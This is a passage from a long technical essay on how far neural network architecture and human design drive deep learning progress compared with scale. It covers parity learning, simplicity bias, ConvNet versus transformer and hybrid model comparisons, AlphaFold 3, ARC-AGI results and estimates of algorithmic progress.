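Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the data before each step. In the same paper, Abbe and Sandon proved that this method can't learn parities in polynomial time if the updates contain even a tiny amount of noise, whatever the starting weights.

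Gradient descent works if some small change to the network slightly improves its output. But two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. With two bits, for example, the rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" agree on 00 and 11 and disagree on 01 and 10. A network that has learned the wrong parity is therefore no more accurate than one that guesses.

The same is true of nearly everything else the network might compute. For any yes-or-no function, the squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to 1, so the average is 2^(−n), or about 10^(−30) with 100 bits. Averaging over all the data therefore leaves almost no trace of the secret subset, and the noise hides what remains. The noise can be so small that adding it to the labels would not stop the storage method from working, because exponentially small noise is enough to hide the trace. Parities on a fixed,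 small number of bits are still learnable, because the network can have a unit for every possible subset of that size.

Training on single examples avoids this cancellation. The gradient from one example can carry all the information in that example, and the emulation stores it.

Abbe and colleagues later showed that batch size matters only relative to the precision of the arithmetic. One example changes an average over m examples by roughly 1/m. Rounding more coarsely than that can erase the example, but with finer rounding it can be recovered. They proved that full-batch gradient descent on m examples, with gradients recorded in steps smaller than 1/(8m), can imitate any learner that uses those examples. For a million examples, 23 bits of precision are enough. With 8 bits, their guarantee covers batches of fewer than 32 examples. They note that practitioners often train deep networks with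 only a few bits of precision, so the limitation could apply to real systems.

These positive results still depend on specially designed starting weights. Abbe and Sandon believe that a network with random starting weights can't learn parities in polynomial time, even with stochastic gradient descent, but they didn't prove it. In a small experiment, they trained a network with random starting weights and three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each of the 169 squares was black with probability one half, and the task was to classify the number of black squares as odd or even. The network fit the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The storage method would have needed fewer than 200 useful examples to solve the task.

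### Do real data suit real networks?

In photographs, unlike in parity problems, a single pixel can be slightly correlated with the answer. Abbe and Sandon give the example of a network that has to recognise the objects in a picture. The objects are related to whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably computes something slightly correlated with that pixel, so gradient descent has an initial correlation to improve on.

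Goldblum and colleagues claim more generally that real datasets from very different fields have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. If so, one inductive bias could suit many fields.

In one experiment, researchers trained convolutional networks designed for images on tables of data, to predict things such as whether people would click on an advertisement or whether a flight would be late. They made each feature in a table into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels then had nothing to do with each other, but the networks still performed well on data they had not seen.

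To explain this, the researchers used a bound on the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network. The bound holds because a fixed classifier is unlikely to do much better on a large training set than on new data. Among many classifiers, one might do so by chance, but few classifiers have short descriptions, so chance is a less plausible explanation when one of those fits the training set.

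With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, if a network compresses to 1,000 bytes, its error on new data is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that compresses to a megabyte has no useful guarantee. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well.

For the tables, the bound came close to the measured error, and the researchers concluded that a preference for simplicity explained almost all of the networks' success. But they had made the networks easy to compress by allowing only 250 to 2,000 independent adjustments to the weights during training. The result shows that short, accurate solutions exist inside a convolutional network and that training can find them, but not that a convolutional network is as good for tables as a network designed for them.

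Language models provided more direct evidence of a bias toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in much smaller ones.

GPT-3 might have learned its preference for simplicity from training on text, so the paper also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. These produced a million binary strings, each ten symbols long. Strings that repeated a short pattern were exponentially more common than more complex ones, so even an untrained network has some bias towards simplicity. But repetition is a very basic kind of simplicity, and a model that repeats itself may not prefer simple explanations in general.

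The parity experiment shows that an ordinary network doesn't always find a short program that fits its training data. "Count the black squares and say whether the number is odd" is such a program, yet the network learned the training images without finding it. So networks must be biased towards functions that are simple in some narrower sense than Kolmogorov complexity. As in Solomonoff induction, what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe functions, and a neural network's architecture does much to determine that language. Goldblum and colleagues themselves describe transformers as limited, because a transformer performs a bounded amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Other researchers have found that transformers learn shortcuts on such problems and fail on new cases.

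They also think the architecture matters more than the optimiser. Networks can generalise well after full-batch training, and even when researchers find the weights without gradients, so the randomness in stochastic gradient descent can't be the main reason they generalise. In their view, a good architecture makes good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. This partly supports Sutton's remark that people, rather than gradient descent, deserve the credit for good generalisation.

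### Choosing among 100 million models

Even if no architecture is best for everything, a computer could still choose one for each task. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this is safer than it sounds, even with so many candidates that the winner might seem to owe its score to luck. For example, the computer could train 100 million different models and keep the one that does best on 20,000 validation examples that none of them used in training.

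The bound above shows that luck plays only a small part. If all 100 million models have equal weight, K ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 100 million, about 18.4. Goldblum and colleagues report that, with a probability above 99%, the winner's error on new data will exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points. The formula gives 2.4 points, so the guarantee is slightly stronger than they claimed. Every tenfold increase in the number of models adds only 2.3 to the logarithm.

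They also consider every architecture that fits into a short piece of code, since researchers have written a nearly state-of-the-art vision model in 280 characters. They expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough to choose among these too. That seems optimistic, because at 8 bits per character the code is 2,240 bits long, and with 50,000 validation examples the bound allows a gap of about 12 points.

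The larger problem is the computation required, which is also Byrnes's objection to searching for learning algorithms. Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical. The calculation removes one objection to automated design, because validation data can reliably identify a good architecture among an enormous number of bad ones. But it doesn't show that any of the candidates is good, and someone or something still has to propose a good one and supply the compute to train it.

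Combining designs may let people avoid some of these choices. Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network that does well on small image datasets, with a vision transformer that does better on a large one. They averaged the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, so nobody had to choose between the networks, although people had designed both.

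### Preferences instead of restrictions

Wilson (2025), one of the same researchers, develops this idea further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and recommends "soft" inductive biases, which favour some solutions without ruling any out. A convolution is a hard bias. To soften it, an engineer could take the penalised fully connected network that Merity considered and also penalise differences between weights that a convolution would share.

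Polynomial fitting illustrates the advantage. A curve with powers up to x¹⁵ can fit complicated data, but with few examples it tends to wiggle between them. Wilson added a penalty that grows with the power, so the curve uses high powers only when the data require them. In tests on three problems, the penalised curve did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised curve of the same degree, for every amount of data.

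Neural networks can benefit in the same way. Wilson cites earlier work on molecules, whose properties stay the same when they rotate. Networks with a soft preference for this symmetry did as well as networks that had it built in. When a symmetry was only approximate or didn't exist, the soft version did much better. Trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do, because the way convolutional networks sample an image disturbs their built-in symmetry.

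If these results hold widely, people won't have to know exactly which assumptions suit each domain, which makes a universal learner more plausible. But people still have to decide what the learner should prefer and how strongly. For example, a soft preference for rotational symmetry helps with molecules only because someone thought to include it.

Wilson also argues that a preference for simplicity isn't unique to deep learning. Simple linear models and older statistical methods can reproduce several of deep learning's supposedly mysterious properties, such as fitting random labels perfectly while still generalising from real ones. But he lists "relative universality" among the ways deep learning differs from other methods, so the shared preference for simplicity can't fully explain it.

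His version of the bound measures the length of the trained network given its architecture, so the architecture does not add to that length. This is legitimate as long as people choose the architecture before they see the training data. The guarantee is therefore the same whether they guessed the architecture on the first attempt or found it after years of failures on other datasets.

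## Whether architecture still matters at large scale

In 2018, computer vision researchers used a different kind of network for almost every task. For example, a network that could name the object in a photograph could not locate a person's joints. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, described a "growing zoo" of architectures and gave it as one reason why deep networks were not general-purpose.

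Transformers have since taken over many of these tasks. The transformer may be better than the alternatives, so that people had to find it, or most sensible architectures may perform about equally well given enough data and compute, so that the choice hardly mattered. The best evidence comes from experiments that train different architectures under similar conditions. How much the choice matters depends a lot on how different the architectures are.

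### Convolutions and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the tokens of a sentence. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, and by 2023 many researchers believed that convolutional networks could not match its performance on very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this belief with NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021. They trained these networks on about 4 billion labelled images and changed nothing in the architecture except its size. The largest training run took 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, about 275 times as many as the smallest.

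The loss on new images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models. After further training on ImageNet, the best NFNet was about as accurate as the best vision transformers.

| Network | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
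| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

This is a rough tie. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from other papers, where the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller set of images. They also estimated the transformers' computing time on the type of chip they had optimised the NFNets for.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the performance of "a sensibly designed model" depends most on compute and data. They define this as a model that can express enough functions and keeps its gradients stable. Arbitrary deep networks usually don't meet both conditions.

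Convolutional networks also needed some redesign to catch up with vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that is competitive with leading vision transformers. Researchers had examined many of its design choices separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them. Many of the papers that favoured transformers had compared them with the original residual network, a weak baseline by then. So the choice between convolution and attention mattered less than people had thought, partly because smaller choices within each family mattered more.

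### Taking the assumptions out

A harder test removes the assumptions about images altogether. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers that are given no information about which pixels are neighbours.

With no extra data, their best perceptron classified 31.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69.7% for a small residual network. Pretraining perceptrons on about 12 million other images raised their ImageNet accuracy to 51.5%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.5%, above the residual network's 93.2%.

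Bachmann and colleagues concluded that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias, but their results support a weaker claim. The residual network, trained without the extra 12 million images, still beat the perceptron by 18 percentage points on ImageNet. Part of that gap may come from resolution, since the researchers shrank the perceptrons' images to 64 × 64 pixels to save computation. They ran all the experiments on a single graphics chip, so the results can't show how well a perceptron would perform if it were trained with as much computation as a large vision transformer.

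The researchers also restored some of the missing assumptions by randomly cropping and flipping the training images. When they left this out of pretraining, one network's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.7% to 15.2% on ImageNet. Convolutional networks also benefit from random cropping and flipping, but perceptrons depend on it far more. The best perceptrons also had residual connections.

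Built-in structure can also substitute for data in making networks resemble animal brains. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how well artificial networks match activity in the parts of the primate brain that recognise objects. Purely convolutional networks matched it quite well before any training. Networks with less built-in structure needed much more data to get as close, but long training on large datasets reduced the differences.

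### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Simon and colleagues collect evidence that architectures reaching the same accuracy often do so in similar ways. In one experiment, researchers trained image generators of two designs, one convolutional and one based on transformers, to turn random noise into pictures. When both started from the same noise, they produced nearly identical pictures, so the two designs must have generalized from the training examples in very similar ways.

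Researchers also compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for its inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input.

One way to test whether vision and language models form similar representations is to compare them on 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, then the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If the two models had nothing in common, the lists would overlap by about 1%. Huh and colleagues found that the similarity between vision and language models grew as the language models improved.

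Some of that growth may be an artefact of size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider or deeper networks can score higher on similarity measures even if they have learned nothing in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling how inputs were matched between the networks. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the representations' overall geometry largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at matching distances.

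Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the overall similarity, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best match among many pairs of layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore separates two things that earlier measures had mixed together: which inputs a model relates to each other and what distances it puts between them.

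The agreement about neighbours is good evidence that the structure of the data, more than the architecture, determines much of what a successful network learns. But researchers mostly compare networks that already work well. Two architectures can also converge on the same representation with very different training costs, so the choice between them still matters in practice.

### When the ranking changes with size

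Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in compute in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 language models, with about ten architectures and from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for about 524,000 steps each. They then trained the models further on question answering and language understanding, including a set of difficult tests called SuperGLUE.

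| Architecture | Loss, small → largest | SuperGLUE score, small → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.02 → 1.49 | 65.3 → 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer (attention and convolutions) | 2.04 → 1.55 | 66.2 → 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer (shortens the text between layers) | 2.11 → 1.61 | 58.5 → 68.0 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.10 → 1.75 | 59.9 → 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer (fixed mixing of positions) | 2.15 → 1.61 | 55.1 → 58.9 |
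| Performer (a cheaper approximation of attention) | 2.44 → 2.16 | 51.1 → 52.4 |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored higher on SuperGLUE than the ordinary transformer when both were in the same small size class, but three points lower at the largest size. A researcher who tested only small models would therefore have chosen the design that did worse at the largest size.

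Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's results and found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The transformer's slope was 0.54, compared with 0.32 for lightweight convolutions and 0.25 for Performer. The researchers advised caution about spending a large budget on any design that drastically changes attention.

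Models with the same loss also scored very differently on SuperGLUE. The second-largest ordinary transformer, the largest Funnel Transformer and the largest MLP-Mixer all had a loss of 1.61, but scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9. Many SuperGLUE questions require comparing two pieces of text, and attention can do this directly. One architecture can therefore predict text almost as well as another but be much worse at using what it learned.

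These slopes are rough, since most are based on four or five model sizes, and the researchers warn that they scaled up the Switch Transformer poorly. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker designs would have caught up with more data. Still, a SuperGLUE score that barely changes while a model grows more than tenfold is hard to reconcile with the idea that any reasonable architecture will do.

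### Models with a fixed-size memory

The transformer's most serious rivals in recent years are designs that read text with a memory of constant size. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a transformer has to store keys and values for the whole text. A state-space model replaces this store with a list of numbers h, the state, and updates it at every token:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

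y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, and y_t is the output. The matrix A controls what the model keeps, B what it writes, and C what it reads out. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, B and C depend on the input, much as the gates do in an LSTM. But the update has no nonlinear function between one state and the next, so training can process many steps of the text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

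*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared such models with transformers and with hybrids of the two. Each model had about a billion parameters and the same training compute. The study also included a transformer in which most layers attend only to a recent window of text.

| Architecture | Loss | Average accuracy on five tests | Memory for 8,000 tokens | Score on summarising reports |
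|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 MiB | 20.6 |
| Transformer, mostly windowed | 2.724 | 53.8% | 63 MiB | 18.9 |
| Mamba | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 MiB | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 MiB | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, both within some layers | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 MiB | 20.8 |

The losses are close. The best hybrid's is 1.5% lower than the transformer's, and by the 2020 scaling law, with its exponent of 0.054, the transformer would need roughly a third more compute to match it. But the losses again didn't reflect a large difference in ability, as Mamba did far worse than the transformer at summarising long reports. The hybrids avoided this problem with very little attention, which the alternating hybrid used in only two of its 13 layers.

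The order of the layers also mattered. When the researchers moved an attention layer to the front of a hybrid, the hybrid did worse than either a pure transformer or a pure Mamba model. They suspect that early attention spreads over the whole text and interferes with Mamba's focus on nearby tokens, but they haven't established this.

Smaller tests also found that the ranking depends on size. *DiffuMamba* (2025) compared architectures for language models that refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. At 240 million parameters, pure attention beat both Mamba and a hybrid on four of seven datasets. At 1.3 billion, the hybrid was consistently better. This is the opposite of the trend in Tay's experiment, where the transformer gained on its rivals as the models grew. The fixed-memory designs are also still improving. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that its version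 beat popular baselines at all four sizes tested, though every model was trained on only 100 billion tokens.

### What a hybrid can do that a transformer can't

Speed aside, hybrids might be better than transformers at tracking a long series of changes. In the shell game, somebody hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups around, and a player follows the ball by updating a mental picture after each swap. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long games, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but then it is no longer doing the task in one pass.

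Some recurrent layers can follow the swaps. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, (1, 0), where the 1 marks the ball. Olmo Hybrid uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which can multiply its memory by

I − 2βkkᵀ

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number between 0 and 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, this turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the layer has swapped the cups. The original Gated DeltaNet had no factor of 2 in this formula. It would turn (1, 0) into (½, ½) and lose track of the ball.

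Recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, so they can't reliably look up one item in a very long list, which attention does well. Some tasks require both tracking changes and looking up items, such as a computer program that swaps several variables many times and then uses one of them to select an item from a long list. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve this task for any length, while a transformer or a recurrent network alone cannot, under the same conjecture.

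Small models trained on such programs showed the same pattern. With 128 swaps, the hybrid was still almost perfect, but without the factor of 2 it got 57% right on questions where guessing gives 50%. Several released hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, don't have this factor. A tiny design decision can determine whether a network learns a task at all, though this task was artificial and chosen to show the difference.

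Trained hybrid language models seem to divide the work similarly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that their recurrent layers help build the query and attention then does the lookup. This is also one of the two methods in Merrill's proof.

### How much a hybrid saves

To test whether any of this helps with ordinary text, Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI took Olmo 3, their own transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. They trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept nearly everything else the same. The hybrid model matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer.

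At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at writing code. After a second stage of training, it led in all five main groups of tests. That stage used slightly different data and a larger batch size, so the pretraining result is the cleaner comparison. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method to handle longer texts.

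The researchers then trained 35 smaller versions of each architecture, with up to a billion parameters, on identical data. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. When they set both exponents to 0.22 for all architectures, the hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The full fit predicts a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion.

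The hybrid's advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. When the researchers let the exponents vary, the uncertainty ranges for the hybrid and the transformer overlapped for every number in the formula. At a training budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss was 0.04 lower, but the data were also compatible with a small advantage for the transformer. The figure for 70 billion parameters is extrapolated from models at most a seventieth of that size.

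If the exponents are the same, a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper. Tay's slopes varied much more, but his team included some radical changes to attention that performed badly. Merrill's team compared designs that had survived years of research, so they were already close in quality. The two studies suggest that choosing a good architecture over a bad one makes an enormous difference, while choosing between two good ones makes a modest difference.

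Companies have begun to release hybrids, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which IBM markets to businesses. According to Merrill and colleagues, developers have trained hybrids with up to 9 billion parameters active per token, on up to 36 trillion tokens. But they write that the field has not agreed on whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

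Merrill and colleagues see their work as consistent with "The Bitter Lesson". They recommend making an architecture able to express as many tasks as possible while keeping it trainable and fast, then letting gradient descent find the right solution. People still designed the network, but they did so to remove a limitation rather than to add knowledge of grammar or programming.

### How AlphaFold lost some of its geometry

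Language models can be trained on trillions of tokens, so they may not be typical of deep learning. Protein structure should be a good field for built-in knowledge, because its geometry is well understood and there is much less data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. When DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 of these shapes experimentally.

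*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with many built-in assumptions about protein structure. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network repeatedly updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both to a third amino acid. A later part of the network gives each amino acid a position and an orientation in space, and processes them with a form of attention whose result doesn't change when the whole protein rotates or moves.

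AlphaFold 3 dropped much of this. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the geometric part with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. The model works on plain coordinates and has no built-in symmetry under rotation. Instead, the researchers randomly rotated and shifted the training examples so the network could learn from data that orientation doesn't matter. AlphaFold 3 also handled DNA, RNA and small molecules, which would have been awkward to describe in terms of amino acids, and it predicted complexes of several proteins more accurately than its predecessor.

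AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in assumption of rotational symmetry, which data could easily replace, and that is mostly a victory for general methods. An early hint came in 2021, when Jumper's team removed the special attention from AlphaFold 2 and lost little accuracy, as long as the network could still run several times and refine its own output. But AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates, which build in an assumption about how distances constrain each other.

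Removing the geometry also caused problems. Many molecules have mirror-image forms that behave differently in the body, and AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark. It also tended to predict compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The researchers reduced this second problem by adding predictions from an AlphaFold 2 system, which showed such regions as long loose ribbons, to the training data. So the newer network learned part of its behaviour from an older one that depended on geometry built in by people.

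AlphaFold 3 also differed from AlphaFold 2 in its data, training and range of molecules, so this was not a controlled comparison. It does show that engineers can remove a built-in assumption when they have another way to teach it to the model, but it doesn't show that they can remove all such assumptions.

### Small recursive networks on ARC puzzles

The computer scientist François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can learn a new rule from very few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid.

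Some of the most interesting results in 2025 came from tiny networks that people had designed for puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced one with 7 million parameters and only two layers. The network applies these layers repeatedly, revising a set of working notes several times and then its proposed answer, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than several language models with more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

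The best design depended on the puzzle. Replacing attention with a fully connected layer raised accuracy on Sudoku from about 75% to 87% but reduced it on mazes from 85% to zero. Sudoku grids are small and all have the same layout, whereas the mazes were larger. The design-space view predicts this dependence, because a network trained on about 1,000 puzzles has too little data to make up for the wrong structure.

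But researchers can easily credit the wrong part of a design. An earlier network of this type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two modules that ran at different speeds, loosely based on the brain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) that replacing these modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points of the original model's score. Repeatedly refining the answer contributed much more than the special modules did.

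General-purpose models then overtook the small networks by a wide margin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The small network had to train on examples from each puzzle it would face, while Claude Opus 5 could read a new puzzle in its prompt.

This agrees with Sutton's account of chess and Go, but it doesn't show that the small design was bad. The large model used vastly more data and compute, and its developers had been able to learn from the public ARC puzzles for years. Nobody has shown that a general model could reach 45% with 7 million parameters. The purpose-built network may still be the better choice for someone with only 1,000 examples and a small budget.

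### Design outside the network

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced still grids with interactive environments where a player has to find out what to do by acting. People can solve all of them, but the highest score among leading models at the time was 0.5%.

In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the program that passes observations to a model, carries out the actions it chooses and determines what the model can see of its own history. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model at any moment.

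So software outside the network took the same model from failing more than a third of the benchmark to failing almost none of it. The Next Web (2026) used the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which is fair for the last 37 points. But the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months came from better models, and the foundation treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare them. We can't tell from the scores how much of that rise came from architecture and how much from data, training and compute.

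A long game produces more information than a model can usefully attend to, so the system has to select what to keep. Astra's harness does this with ordinary software. An LSTM does it inside the network with a forget gate, and Mamba does it there with a fixed-size state. Similarly, a transformer that writes out each swap in the shell game uses its own text as the memory that a recurrent layer would provide.

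Some of the design has therefore moved outside the network, but the hybrids show that some remains inside. Supporters of a universal learner could say that managing context is a general skill and that better models will eventually do it themselves. Those who favor the design-space view could point out that OpenAI's engineers built the features that made the difference.

The disagreement depends on how widely such a harness works. If OpenAI's features help unchanged with many kinds of long task, they are another general invention, like the residual connection. If people have to redesign the harness for every kind of task, the network might still count as a universal learner, but the system around it would not be general.

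## How much progress came from design

Head-to-head comparisons show how much one design choice helps, but not how much human design contributed to progress overall. Over the past decade, developers improved their methods and multiplied their compute at the same time, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two before crediting either.

### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some loss and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3. A company that adopts the new method and also buys ten times the compute can reach a performance that would have taken 30 times its original compute with the old method. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute accounts for about two thirds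 of that improvement.

Researchers can estimate such gains by collecting results from many published models and fitting performance against compute and release date. Any improvement over time that compute doesn't explain counts as better methods. They can also retrain a model with one innovation removed and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. Fitting takes less compute than retraining, but it combines the effects of everything that changed over the years, including the training data.

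The answer also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. An early study by OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI objected in *Algorithmic progress* that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because old networks could have reached it with a little more compute. With a hard enough target, algorithms account for almost all the progress, because old networks might never reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a model to ImageNet results and concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly as much as compute.

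### What published models suggest

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each parameter and each token contributed more to performance every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Even so, the paper found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods.

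Anson Ho, the first author, has since described the weaknesses of this approach in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The fit assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also had the most compute, the fit can attribute the effects of one to the other, and the error could approach a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this problem. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related the score to training compute F:

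capability = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a recipe and differ in compute, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which gives an annual gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

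The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because k differs across the three families. The first two imply yearly gains of 5 times and 4 times, but the third implies 20 times. Extra compute seemed to help less in that family, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods, and the researchers don't know why it differed. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year in total. Better methods would have added about 0.3 of those points without any extra compute, but the range is 0.1 to 0.5, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

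A much higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers can match a capability that others have already reached. For each level of capability, the author found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. Across levels, the median gain in training efficiency was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

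Some of the individual lines are hard to believe. The annual gain was about 30,000-fold at one level and twofold at another, the latter based on two models released five weeks apart. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and that models which reason at length before answering shift some of the computation from training to use. The author guessed that the next year's gain would be 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

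Catching up is also easier than going first because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The usual accounts leave out the compute that went into the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's figure is therefore useful for predicting how fast a capability will spread, but it is weak evidence of how much design contributed to first reaching it.

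Ho's best guess is that methods become 10 times more efficient each year, though he finds such numbers "quite fishy". GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Removing the innovations

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

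| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain from the modern choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of layers | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
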